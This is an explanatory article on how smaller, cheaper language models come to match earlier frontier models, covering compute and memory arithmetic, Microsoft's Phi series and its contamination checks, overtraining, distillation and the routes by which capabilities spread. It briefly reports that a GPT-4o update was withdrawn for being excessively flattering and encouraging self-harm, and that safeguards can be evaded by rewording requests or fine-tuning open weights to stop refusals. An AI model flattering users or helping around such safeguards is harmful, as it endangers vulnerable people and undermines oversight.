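# Smaller and cheaper AI models that match earlier frontier models, and how to forecast the spread of AI capabilities

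## What does it mean for a small model to match an earlier large one?

Phi-3-mini, a language model Microsoft released in April 2024, is small enough to run on a phone. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes running it on an iPhone 14 with no network connection, where it wrote more than 12 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, faster than most people read. It correctly answered 68.8% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that ran in data centres and powered the original ChatGPT, scored 71.4% when Microsoft tested it the same way.

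New abilities tend to appear first in frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, which are usually also among the largest and most expensive. The same abilities later appear in models that cost far less to run. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 E4B, a 2026 model for phones and laptops with effectively 4.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 69.4% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3, a model from the previous generation with 27 billion parameters, scored 67.6%. How much we can conclude from such comparisons depends on what counts as small and what the test measures.

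### Size, arithmetic and memory

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. After training, the parameters stay fixed. Running the model to get answers is called inference.

A model's size is usually measured by its parameter count. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts the count at 117 million for GPT-1, 175 billion for GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Companies often keep the sizes of their closed models secret, so outsiders have to guess. Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters because OpenAI served it much faster and more cheaply than GPT-4, but he added that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of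 two. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 either, so only one of the two models in the phone comparison has a known size. The ratio is firmer for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that has 45 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as Phi-3-mini, and scored 70.5% on MMLU in Microsoft's tests.

Size determines how much arithmetic a model needs. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result, and each of those two calculations costs as much as the forward pass did. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives the resulting rules of thumb:

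- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training therefore took roughly 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and each token the model reads or writes takes about 2 × 3.8 billion, or 7.6 billion FLOP. These estimates leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. In a large model, attention takes up most of the compute only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens, but in smaller models this happens at shorter lengths.

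The word "active" is needed because mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel blocks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion for any one token. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as Phi-3-mini, whose 3.8 billion parameters are all active. It needs much more memory, though, because all 25.2 billion parameters must be loaded in case they are needed for the next token. Epoch AI has warned that the active count alone is a misleading guide to running costs, because chips often spend longer fetching parameters from memory than multiplying them. Its rough rule is that a model using an eighth of its parameters per token costs about as much to run on short texts as an ordinary model half its total size.

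Memory is the limit that decides whether a phone can run a model at all. The rule is simple:

- memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it at 16 bits per parameter, which takes 7.6 gigabytes of memory. They then rounded each parameter to 4 bits, a step called quantization, which reduced the total to 1.9 gigabytes (3.8 billion × 4 ÷ 8). Microsoft's figure is about 1.8 because it uses binary gigabytes. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, advises adding up to 20% for working space when running a model. Training needs far more memory, so a phone that runs Phi-3-mini comfortably could not have trained it. The standard training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, including the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps, or about 61 gigabytes for Phi-3-mini before any intermediate results.

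Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits instead of using fewer parameters, but it lowers the model's quality. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a 12-gigabyte iPhone has about 6 gigabytes available for a model, and the 27-billion-parameter model that the company started from takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. PrismML cut it to 3.9 gigabytes by storing little more than one bit per parameter. In the company's own tests, the average score over 15 benchmarks fell from 85.0 to 76.1, and the score for using tools and acting as an agent fell from 80 to 66. Parameter count is therefore an imperfect guide to what fits on a device. In its phone benchmark, *Consumer Inference Systems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis instead defines a small model as one that fits in 8 gigabytes after quantization, including the memory it needs to process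 an 8,000-token text. That definition seems more useful for determining who can run a model.

### What a matching score shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Two models match on it when they score about the same under the same conditions. Even small changes in those conditions can affect scores. Microsoft's developers found that putting two hash signs before each question noticeably improved Phi-3-mini's results on many tests. They left the trick out of their published numbers and ran every model through the same procedure. When two scores come from different procedures, a gap of two or three points may reflect only formatting.

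A small model that matches a larger one on one test can still fall far behind it on another. Phi-3-mini matched GPT-3.5 fairly closely on exam questions and some kinds of reasoning, but on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, it scored 64.0% to GPT-3.5's 85.8%. Microsoft attributed this gap to Phi-3-mini's size, because a model with so few parameters can't store that many facts, though a search engine can supply some of them. Microsoft had also trained the model mostly on English text.

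A test also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability in its name. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes the term from psychology, where researchers needed it for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Benchmarks of "reasoning" also try to measure something that cannot be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report scores as if they were capabilities, although wrong answer keys and contamination (test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data) can distort the scores. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tasks in invented languages that were hard for models with strong results on established tests, including 95.3% on a test of commonsense sentence completion. Its explanation is that at least some of the established tests do not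 require the ability they are supposed to measure. It also cites earlier work in which scores on school mathematics problems fell once researchers altered the problems.

These faults distort a comparison between a small model and an older large one only to the extent that they affect the two unequally, and there is reason to expect that they do. Test questions and answers circulate online for years, so they have had more time to end up in the newer, smaller model's training data. Its developers have also had longer to learn which kinds of text raise the scores. Both effects would make small models look closer to earlier large ones than they are, though we can't tell from this how much closer.

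A tie near the top of the scale is also weak evidence because scores there have little room to differ. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Almost any two modern ones will therefore tie. Tests are more informative when the older model still made many mistakes on them, as GPT-3.5 did on MMLU. The paper uses "performance" only for a directly measured quantity, such as the error on a test set, and "capability" for the problems a model can solve in the real world. Equal scores show that two models have equal performance on a test. Inferring that they have equal capability is more reasonable when they also tie on several unrelated tests, preferably new ones.

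### Three quantities that can fall separately

"The same capability for less" can refer to the number of parameters needed, the cost of training a model that has the capability, or the price of using one. People often conflate these, but one can fall while another rises.

Phi-3-mini is very small, but it wasn't especially cheap to train. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed training budget is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, which would be 76 billion tokens for Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters. Microsoft used 3.3 trillion, nearly 870 per parameter. By the same rule, that much compute could have trained a model of about 25 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Developers make this trade, called overtraining, on purpose. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that extra training data allows a smaller model of the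 same quality, which then costs less each time someone uses it.

The monetary cost of training is the number of operations times the price per operation. It falls when better methods or data reduce the operations needed for a given performance (algorithmic progress), and when chips get cheaper. A single training run is a large one-off expense that matters mainly to those who want to build their own model.

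The price of use is what a customer pays for an answer, which is the price per token times the number of tokens. This price includes the supplier's profit margin and depends on how efficiently the supplier runs its hardware. The number of tokens has become important since developers began training models to reason at length before they reply. A small model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees generates eleven times as many tokens as the visible answer contains, so it can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. Gemma 4 E4B reasons in this way, but the Gemma 3 model whose score it beat did not. Part of Gemma 4 E4B's advantage may therefore come from extra computation during use, which the parameter count does not reflect.

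Analysts such as Erdil infer the sizes of closed models partly from their prices, so a falling price and a falling size estimate are not independent evidence.

### How a capability reaches new hands

Suppose only one company has a model with some capability. Others can get that capability in five ways, each of which depends on different costs.

The easiest way to get a model's capabilities is to buy them as a service. The company keeps the model on its own computers, and customers send it requests through an app or an API (an interface for other programs). Customers need no special hardware or expertise, so the price determines how many of them there are. This is also the only channel in which the supplier can monitor users or refuse them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), that control lets the supplier check who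 customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce rules, and repair or withdraw a model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. The control is far from perfect, since users can sometimes word a request to get around the safeguards.

A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The main constraint is then memory, which depends on the number of parameters and the bits each one takes. The version of Gemma 4 E2B that Google offers for phones takes up 2.58 gigabytes and generates 56 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro. Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model and train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have modified for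 that purpose. No one can recall the weights after release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update, but it could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the collected outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model is available only as a service, its supplier may notice this and block the developer's access. But the supplier has no control over the people who use the distilled model.

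A group with enough money, data and skill can also train a comparable model without access to the original. The cost of training is the deciding factor, and more groups can afford to try as it falls. The company that built the original has no control over this and may not know it is happening.

Finally, someone can steal the weights. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Theft spares them the cost of training and gives them the frontier model itself, so they don't have to wait for a smaller one to match it. They still need hardware to run it. By the memory rule, a model of GPT-4's reported size needs 900 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, or at least a dozen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, while a stolen model the size of Phi-3-mini would run on a phone.

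## What did Microsoft's Phi models show?

Phi is a series of small language models that Microsoft Research started in 2023 to find out how far better training data can make up for small size. Two of its researchers, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, had already shown that a model of about 10 million parameters could produce coherent English if trained on simple machine-written stories. The first Phi model applied the same approach to programming, and later ones extended it to general language. Microsoft published many of its intermediate experiments, so outsiders can check how much of the models' performance came from better data, from extra computation, or from training data that resembled the tests.

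### Phi-1's textbooks and exercises

Phi-1, from June 2023, has 1.3 billion parameters and specialises in writing short Python functions. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, argued that ordinary code from the internet is poor teaching material. Many files make no sense without other files, many only define constants or configure windows, and the interesting algorithms often sit inside long functions with little explanation. The team therefore built its own training data:

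1. It started from 35 million Python files and posts, over 35 billion tokens, from a public code collection called The Stack and the question site StackOverflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of them for their educational value to a beginner.
2. A small classifier learned to predict GPT-4's ratings and sorted the rest of the collection. About 6 billion tokens passed.
3. GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. A language model that gets the same request again and again tends to write the same book again and again, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader.
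4. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 short exercises with solutions, some 180 million tokens. Here the team forced variety by constraining the function names.

Microsoft trained Phi-1 with about eight passes through the filtered code and the textbooks, or roughly 51 billion tokens in total. This took just under four days on eight A100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Final training on the exercises took another seven hours.

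The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each one describes a function in words, and the model passes if the code it writes gives the right outputs. Phi-1 solved 50.6% on the first attempt. The paper lists 47% for GPT-3.5, 67% for GPT-4 and 33.6% for StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters.

To see what each ingredient contributed, the team also trained models without some of them. A version with 350 million parameters stopped improving at 12.19% on the unfiltered code, after about 200 billion tokens. With filtered code it reached 17.68% in less than 40% of the training steps, and adding the textbooks brought it to 20.12%. The exercises were the smallest dataset but produced the biggest gain, raising the full-sized model's score from 29% to 51%. They also seemed to help with tasks they did not cover, such as writing programs that use Pygame and Tkinter, libraries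 for games and graphical interfaces. Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that the exercises had helped the model reorganise knowledge from its earlier training, though their evidence is a handful of worked examples.

Microsoft released the model but, for commercial reasons, withheld some details of how it generated the training data, so others could only approximate its method.

### From Python to general language

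Phi-1.5, released in September 2023, had the same size and architecture as Phi-1. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on science, daily life and how other people think, generated from 20,000 hand-picked topics. On five tests of common sense, the model beat Llama-7B, a Meta model with five times as many parameters. Training took about 1,500 chip-hours, against more than 80,000 for Llama-7B. But Phi-1.5 scored lower on HellaSwag, with 47.6% to Llama-7B's 56.2%. In that test, models choose the most likely continuation of a scene, which relies more on remembered knowledge.

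Phi-2, from December 2023, has 2.7 billion parameters. Microsoft reported that it matched models 25 times larger that had learned from ordinary data.

The Phi-3 models of April 2024 came in three sizes and were trained in two phases. The first used mostly web pages, filtered by educational level, to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined a stricter selection of those pages with synthetic text meant to teach reasoning. The developers also removed facts that they thought would waste a small model's capacity, such as the result of a particular Premier League football match, which might be worth learning for a frontier model but not for one that fits on a phone.

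The table lists the whole series up to Phi-4, with training compute estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The Phi-3 report does not state how many tokens Phi-2 was trained on, so its compute entry is blank.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 50.6% | – |
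| Phi-1.5 | Sept 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 34.1% | 37.6% |
| Phi-2 | Dec 2023 | 2.7 billion | – | – | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Phi-3-small | April 2024 | 7 billion | 4.8 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 61.0% | 75.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 62.2% | 78.0% |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 82.6% | 84.8% |
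| GPT-3.5, for comparison | – | unpublished | unpublished | – | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Microsoft changed its testing procedure over the years, so small differences between rows mean little. Phi-3-medium, for instance, scored 62.2% on HumanEval in the Phi-3 report and 67.8% in the Phi-4 report.

### Did only the data change?

The Phi-3 report includes a sample conversation in which the developers tell Phi-3-mini that it rivals ChatGPT "solely by changing the training data". This is fair as a statement about architecture, since Phi-3-mini has much the same structure as Meta's Llama-2. But the developers also increased the amount of data, and good text did not replace computation. Between Phi-1 and Phi-3-mini, the parameter count grew about 3-fold and the number of training tokens about 65-fold, so training compute rose about 190-fold in ten months.

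The compute column also omits what larger models used to generate the training data. GPT-3.5 produced up to 1.2 billion tokens for Phi-1. If GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters, as the Phi-1 paper states, generating the textbooks and exercises took about 2 × 175 billion × 1.2 billion, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly as much as training Phi-1. That estimate excludes the compute used to train GPT-3.5. A group repeating the recipe needs access to a stronger model, but a paid subscription is enough.

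Comparing models of the same size shows the effect of data quality most clearly. Li and colleagues trained a second 1.3-billion-parameter model, the same size as Phi-1.5, on only filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text. It solved fewer than 3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, while Phi-1.5 solved 40.2% by writing short programs. On HumanEval, a coding test, it scored 17.2% to Phi-1.5's 34.1%. The two were level on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can guess how an everyday scene continues. The synthetic text therefore helped a great deal with arithmetic and code, but not with predicting everyday events.

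Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, but also fixed the number of training tokens. They gave one set of models 4 passes over a body of synthetic text and another set 12, and filled the rest of the training with new web pages. The models given 12 passes did better on MMLU, although they had seen less new material.

Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft, but researchers at Tencent and Peking University have since tested the textbook idea on their own models. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) experimented with a late stage of training that used 200 billion tokens, 8% of them from real books. They replaced those books with synthetic textbooks and kept everything else the same. The average score over 28 benchmarks rose by 1.09 points. Rewriting source documents one at a time, without assembling them into planned books,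 gave no improvement over the real books. The one-point gain is far smaller than the jumps in the Phi papers, but the experiment changed only a small slice of the data in a much larger model. The results suggest that the benefit of synthetic text depends partly on how it is organised.

### Facts, and the step from 7 to 14 billion parameters

Microsoft attributed Phi-3-mini's low score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, to the model's small size, but the company's results suggest that the training data contributed too. Phi-3-small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3-mini but scored 58.1%, compared with Phi-3-mini's 64.0%. Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 75.2%, slightly above Phi-3-medium, which is twice its size.

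To measure the effect of the data directly, Abdin and colleagues later trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with Phi-3-medium, which was trained on both synthetic text and web pages. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, probably because explanations and exercises contain fewer stray facts than the open web. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the TriviaQA deficit shrank to 7.7 points. The team concluded that it still needed ordinary web pages and included some in the training data for Phi-4.

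Phi-3-mini's weakness in languages other than English also depended partly on its training data. Later in 2024, Microsoft released Phi-3.5-mini, which has the same number of parameters but was trained on more multilingual text. Its average score on a multilingual version of MMLU was 55.4, up from 47.3 for Phi-3-mini.

The recipe worked less well as the models grew. MMLU scores rose by 6.9 points from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3-small, but only 2.3 points from Phi-3-small to Phi-3-medium. Microsoft suggested that its data mixture, tuned for small models, might not suit a model with 14 billion parameters.

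This slowdown is hard to see in the average over the report's 20 main tests, which rose by 3.9 points in the first step and 3.1 in the second. However, much of the second gain came from competition mathematics and TriviaQA, the two tests on which Phi-3-small had done clearly worse than the smaller Phi-3-mini. On the other 18 tests, the average gain was about 5 points in the first step and 2 in the second. Part of this difference is to be expected, because Phi-3-small was trained on 45% more tokens than Phi-3-mini, while Phi-3-medium was trained on no more than Phi-3-small, and several scores were already close to the maximum.

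### The charge of contamination

Phi-1's jump from 29% to 51% raised suspicion because the exercises that produced it have the same form as HumanEval problems, a description of a function followed by the code. HumanEval had also been public since 2021, so GPT-3.5 might have seen its problems and reproduced versions of them in the exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

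"Textbooks Are All You Need" first describes a search for 13-word sequences that appeared in both a HumanEval problem and one of phi-1's training exercises. The search found four matches, all coincidences of phrasing. This rules out word-for-word copying, but the search would miss reworded problems.

In a second, more demanding test, the team measured how similar each exercise was to each HumanEval problem in meaning and code structure, deleted the similar exercises and retrained Phi-1 on the rest. The largest cut removed 354,000 exercises, about 40% of the total. The table shows the results next to those of StarCoder with a helpful prompt.

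| HumanEval problems | Phi-1 | Phi-1, retrained without similar exercises | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a close match in the exercises | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without a close match | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Gunasekar and colleagues concluded that contamination does not explain Phi-1's performance, because the retrained model still beat StarCoder overall. But that lead comes entirely from the problems that had close matches. On the other 48 problems, StarCoder solved 15, Phi-1 solved 14 and the retrained model solved 13, so the three performed about equally.

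The retrained model kept a seven-point lead on the 116 problems even without the exercises that most resembled them, so simple copying is not a good explanation either. Most likely, these are typical textbook problems and Phi-1 had been trained very heavily on that type. On less typical problems it was no better than StarCoder. But StarCoder has 12 times as many parameters and took over 200 times as much compute to train, so even a tie is a strong result for a model that only has to handle Python.

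For a third test, a separate group at Microsoft wrote 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 marked the answers from 0 to 10. Phi-1 earned 52% of the marks and StarCoder 51%, whereas they had been 17 points apart on HumanEval. The paper describes Phi-1's score as significantly higher, which is hard to reconcile with a one-point difference on 50 problems. The exercises did help on the new problems, since the model earned 37% before it was trained on them.

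In a further check from outside Microsoft, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI tested whether models had learned the arithmetic in GSM8K or had partly learned the specific test problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from language models. It kept the new set, called GSM1k, private so that the problems could not leak into training data.

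The comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, so the team matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the GSM1k problems than the GSM8K ones, so GSM1k may be a little easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have been trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

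The worst model in the study lost 8 points on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues named two families, Phi and Mistral, that did worse on them across almost all sizes and releases. They also repeated the whole experiment with a different prompt, using worked examples from outside GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
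| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, short-text version | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, long-text version | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium, long-text version | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |

With this many questions, a three-point drop could easily be chance, and several of the figures change a lot from one prompt to the other. The evidence is strongest for Phi-1.5 and fairly good for Phi-2. It is weak for Phi-3 because each version shows a clear drop with one prompt and little or none with the other.

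The small models still roughly match the large ones on new questions, which matters most for the spread of capabilities. Phi-3-mini's short-text version scored 74.8% on GSM1k, and GPT-3.5 scored 75.0%. Phi-2 was slightly ahead of Llama-2-70B on the public test but four points behind on the new one, which is still close for a model with about one twenty-sixth of the parameters. The public benchmark overstated the Phi models' ability by a few points, which is enough to reverse a narrow ranking but far too little to explain their high scores.

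Leaked questions may not be the main cause of the drops. If they were, the models that best predicted the text of the GSM8K questions should show the largest drops, but Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.36, with some striking exceptions. They suggested that developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose among several versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Both explanations would fit Phi, because its synthetic exercises are close in style to the tests, and the Phi-1 team saved a copy of the model after every 1,000 steps of exercise training and kept the best one.

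### Phi-4 and its successors

Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and nearly the same architecture as Phi-3-medium, but it was trained on about twice as many tokens. Synthetic text made up 40% of those tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. The rest came from ordinary web pages, code, and sources such as books and academic papers. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, training took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips, or about 970,000 chip-hours. Phi-1 took fewer than 800 chip-hours on an older and slower chip.

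The training method had also become more elaborate. The team collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. If all the answers agreed, the question was probably too easy, and if they were all different, it was too hard or too vague, so the team kept only the questions in between. After the main training, the team used a new technique called pivotal token search, based on the observation that a solution's success often depends on a few tokens, such as those that choose one algebraic method over another. They stopped the model at different points in a solution, had it finish many times from each point, and measured how often the final answer was right. Where a single token sharply changed the success rate, they trained the model to prefer the token that helped over one that hurt. This stage raised Phi-4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,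 from 47.3% to 53.6%.

Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, and 80.4% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues describe GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher, so these results are evidence that a small model can do more than imitate the model that helped train it. Phi-3-medium, which is the same size as Phi-4, had scored 31.2% and 44.6% on these two tests. A model of 14 billion parameters evidently had plenty of room to improve. This supports Microsoft's suspicion that the earlier data mixture had held Phi-3-medium back, although doubling the training tokens must have helped too.

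GPT-4o stayed well ahead in other respects. It scored 84.8% to Phi-4's 63.0% on following precise instructions, and 39.4 to 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The SimpleQA gap makes Phi-4 look worse than it is, because its developers trained it to decline questions it could not answer, which lowers its score. But Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible-sounding name.

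Microsoft also took more care over contamination this time. It improved the filter that removes test questions from the training data and tested Phi-4 on the American high-school mathematics competitions of November 2024, which took place after it had collected all the data. Phi-4 beat much larger models, including some frontier models. This is better evidence than any of the checks on Phi-1, since nobody could have written training exercises to resemble a competition that had not happened yet. But it covers only mathematics, the subject Phi's training focused on most.

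QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from China that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, did much better in that comparison, averaging 124.5 points out of 150. It used four times as many tokens as Phi-4 and has more than twice as many parameters, so each answer took about ten times as much compute. In April 2025 Microsoft released reasoning versions of Phi-4 that work the same way. It made them by training Phi-4 further on solutions generated by OpenAI's o3-mini.

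By late 2026 Microsoft was replacing Phi in its own products. Its Edge browser had been using Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from February 2025, for tasks that run on the user's computer. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company switched in November 2026 to Aion Instruct, an open-weight model with 2.3 billion parameters. Microsoft describes the new model's quality as comparable to Phi-4-mini's on everyday web tasks such as summarising and writing text, a looser standard than the exam scores the company once used to compare Phi with GPT-3.5. Windows will make a similar change. According to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, the new Windows model has nearly 40% fewer parameters than its predecessor, Phi Silica, and accepts nine times as much input (自由時報, *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍*, 2026). Also in November, the company's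 AI division announced seven more models and advertised them on price (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026).

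## How are small models made to do what large ones did?

Better training data, which the Phi experiments tested, is one of several ways to make a small model more capable. Most of the others save one resource by using more of another.

| Method | What it mainly saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Parameters, and so memory and the price of use | More training compute |
| Distillation | Training compute | Access to a stronger model |
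| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Parameters | More training, and many more tokens per answer |
| Mixture-of-experts | Compute, in training and in use | Memory |
| Fewer bits per parameter | Memory | Some quality |
| Search and other tools | Parameters that would store facts | Extra text to read, and usually a network connection |

### Training a small model for longer

The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

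- loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, a developer with a fixed budget can increase N only by reducing D, and vice versa. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion as the budget grows.

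DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This took about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU. It was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

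The Chinchilla rule minimises only the cost of training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use. They held the loss fixed and looked for the model size that minimises the total:

- lifetime compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its life. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text reaches the same loss and uses 1.7 × 10²² fewer FLOP in total, a 17% reduction.

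| Compute (FLOP) | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters, trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Use, 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.3 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes an extra 0.7 × 10²² FLOP to train but saves 12 billion operations on every token, so it uses less compute overall after about 600 billion tokens. In the first week of September 2026, the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, processed 14.7 trillion tokens, or 600 billion about every seven hours. The weekly total comes from OpenRouter figures cited by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

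Phi-3-mini, trained on roughly 870 tokens per parameter, is a more extreme case. According to the Chinchilla formula, its loss should be about the same as that of a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. Training the larger model would have taken 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 7.5 × 10²² for Phi-3-mini, but running it would take 40 billion operations per token instead of 7.6 billion. After processing about 800 billion tokens, Phi-3-mini would have saved enough compute to offset its extra training.

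This is probably too favourable to the small model, even leaving aside the quality of Phi's data, because the formula is unreliable so far from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout this range, although they took only their smallest size, 150 million parameters, beyond 1,000. It fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict.

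Developers have nevertheless greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 2-7B on 286 tokens per parameter in 2023 and, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3 8B on about 1,900. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. However, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that very long training can make a model harder to adapt to new tasks and more easily damaged by changes to its parameters.

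### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The simplest kind uses only the teacher's text. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

A second kind of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token it could write next. A student trained on all of these probabilities learns more than it could from the chosen token alone, because they show which alternatives were nearly as good. Erdil points out that the more complex methods require access to the teacher's internals, so they are mostly available only to the teacher's developer, unless the teacher is an open-weight model. Erdil thought it likely that OpenAI and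 Anthropic had distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models of their own.

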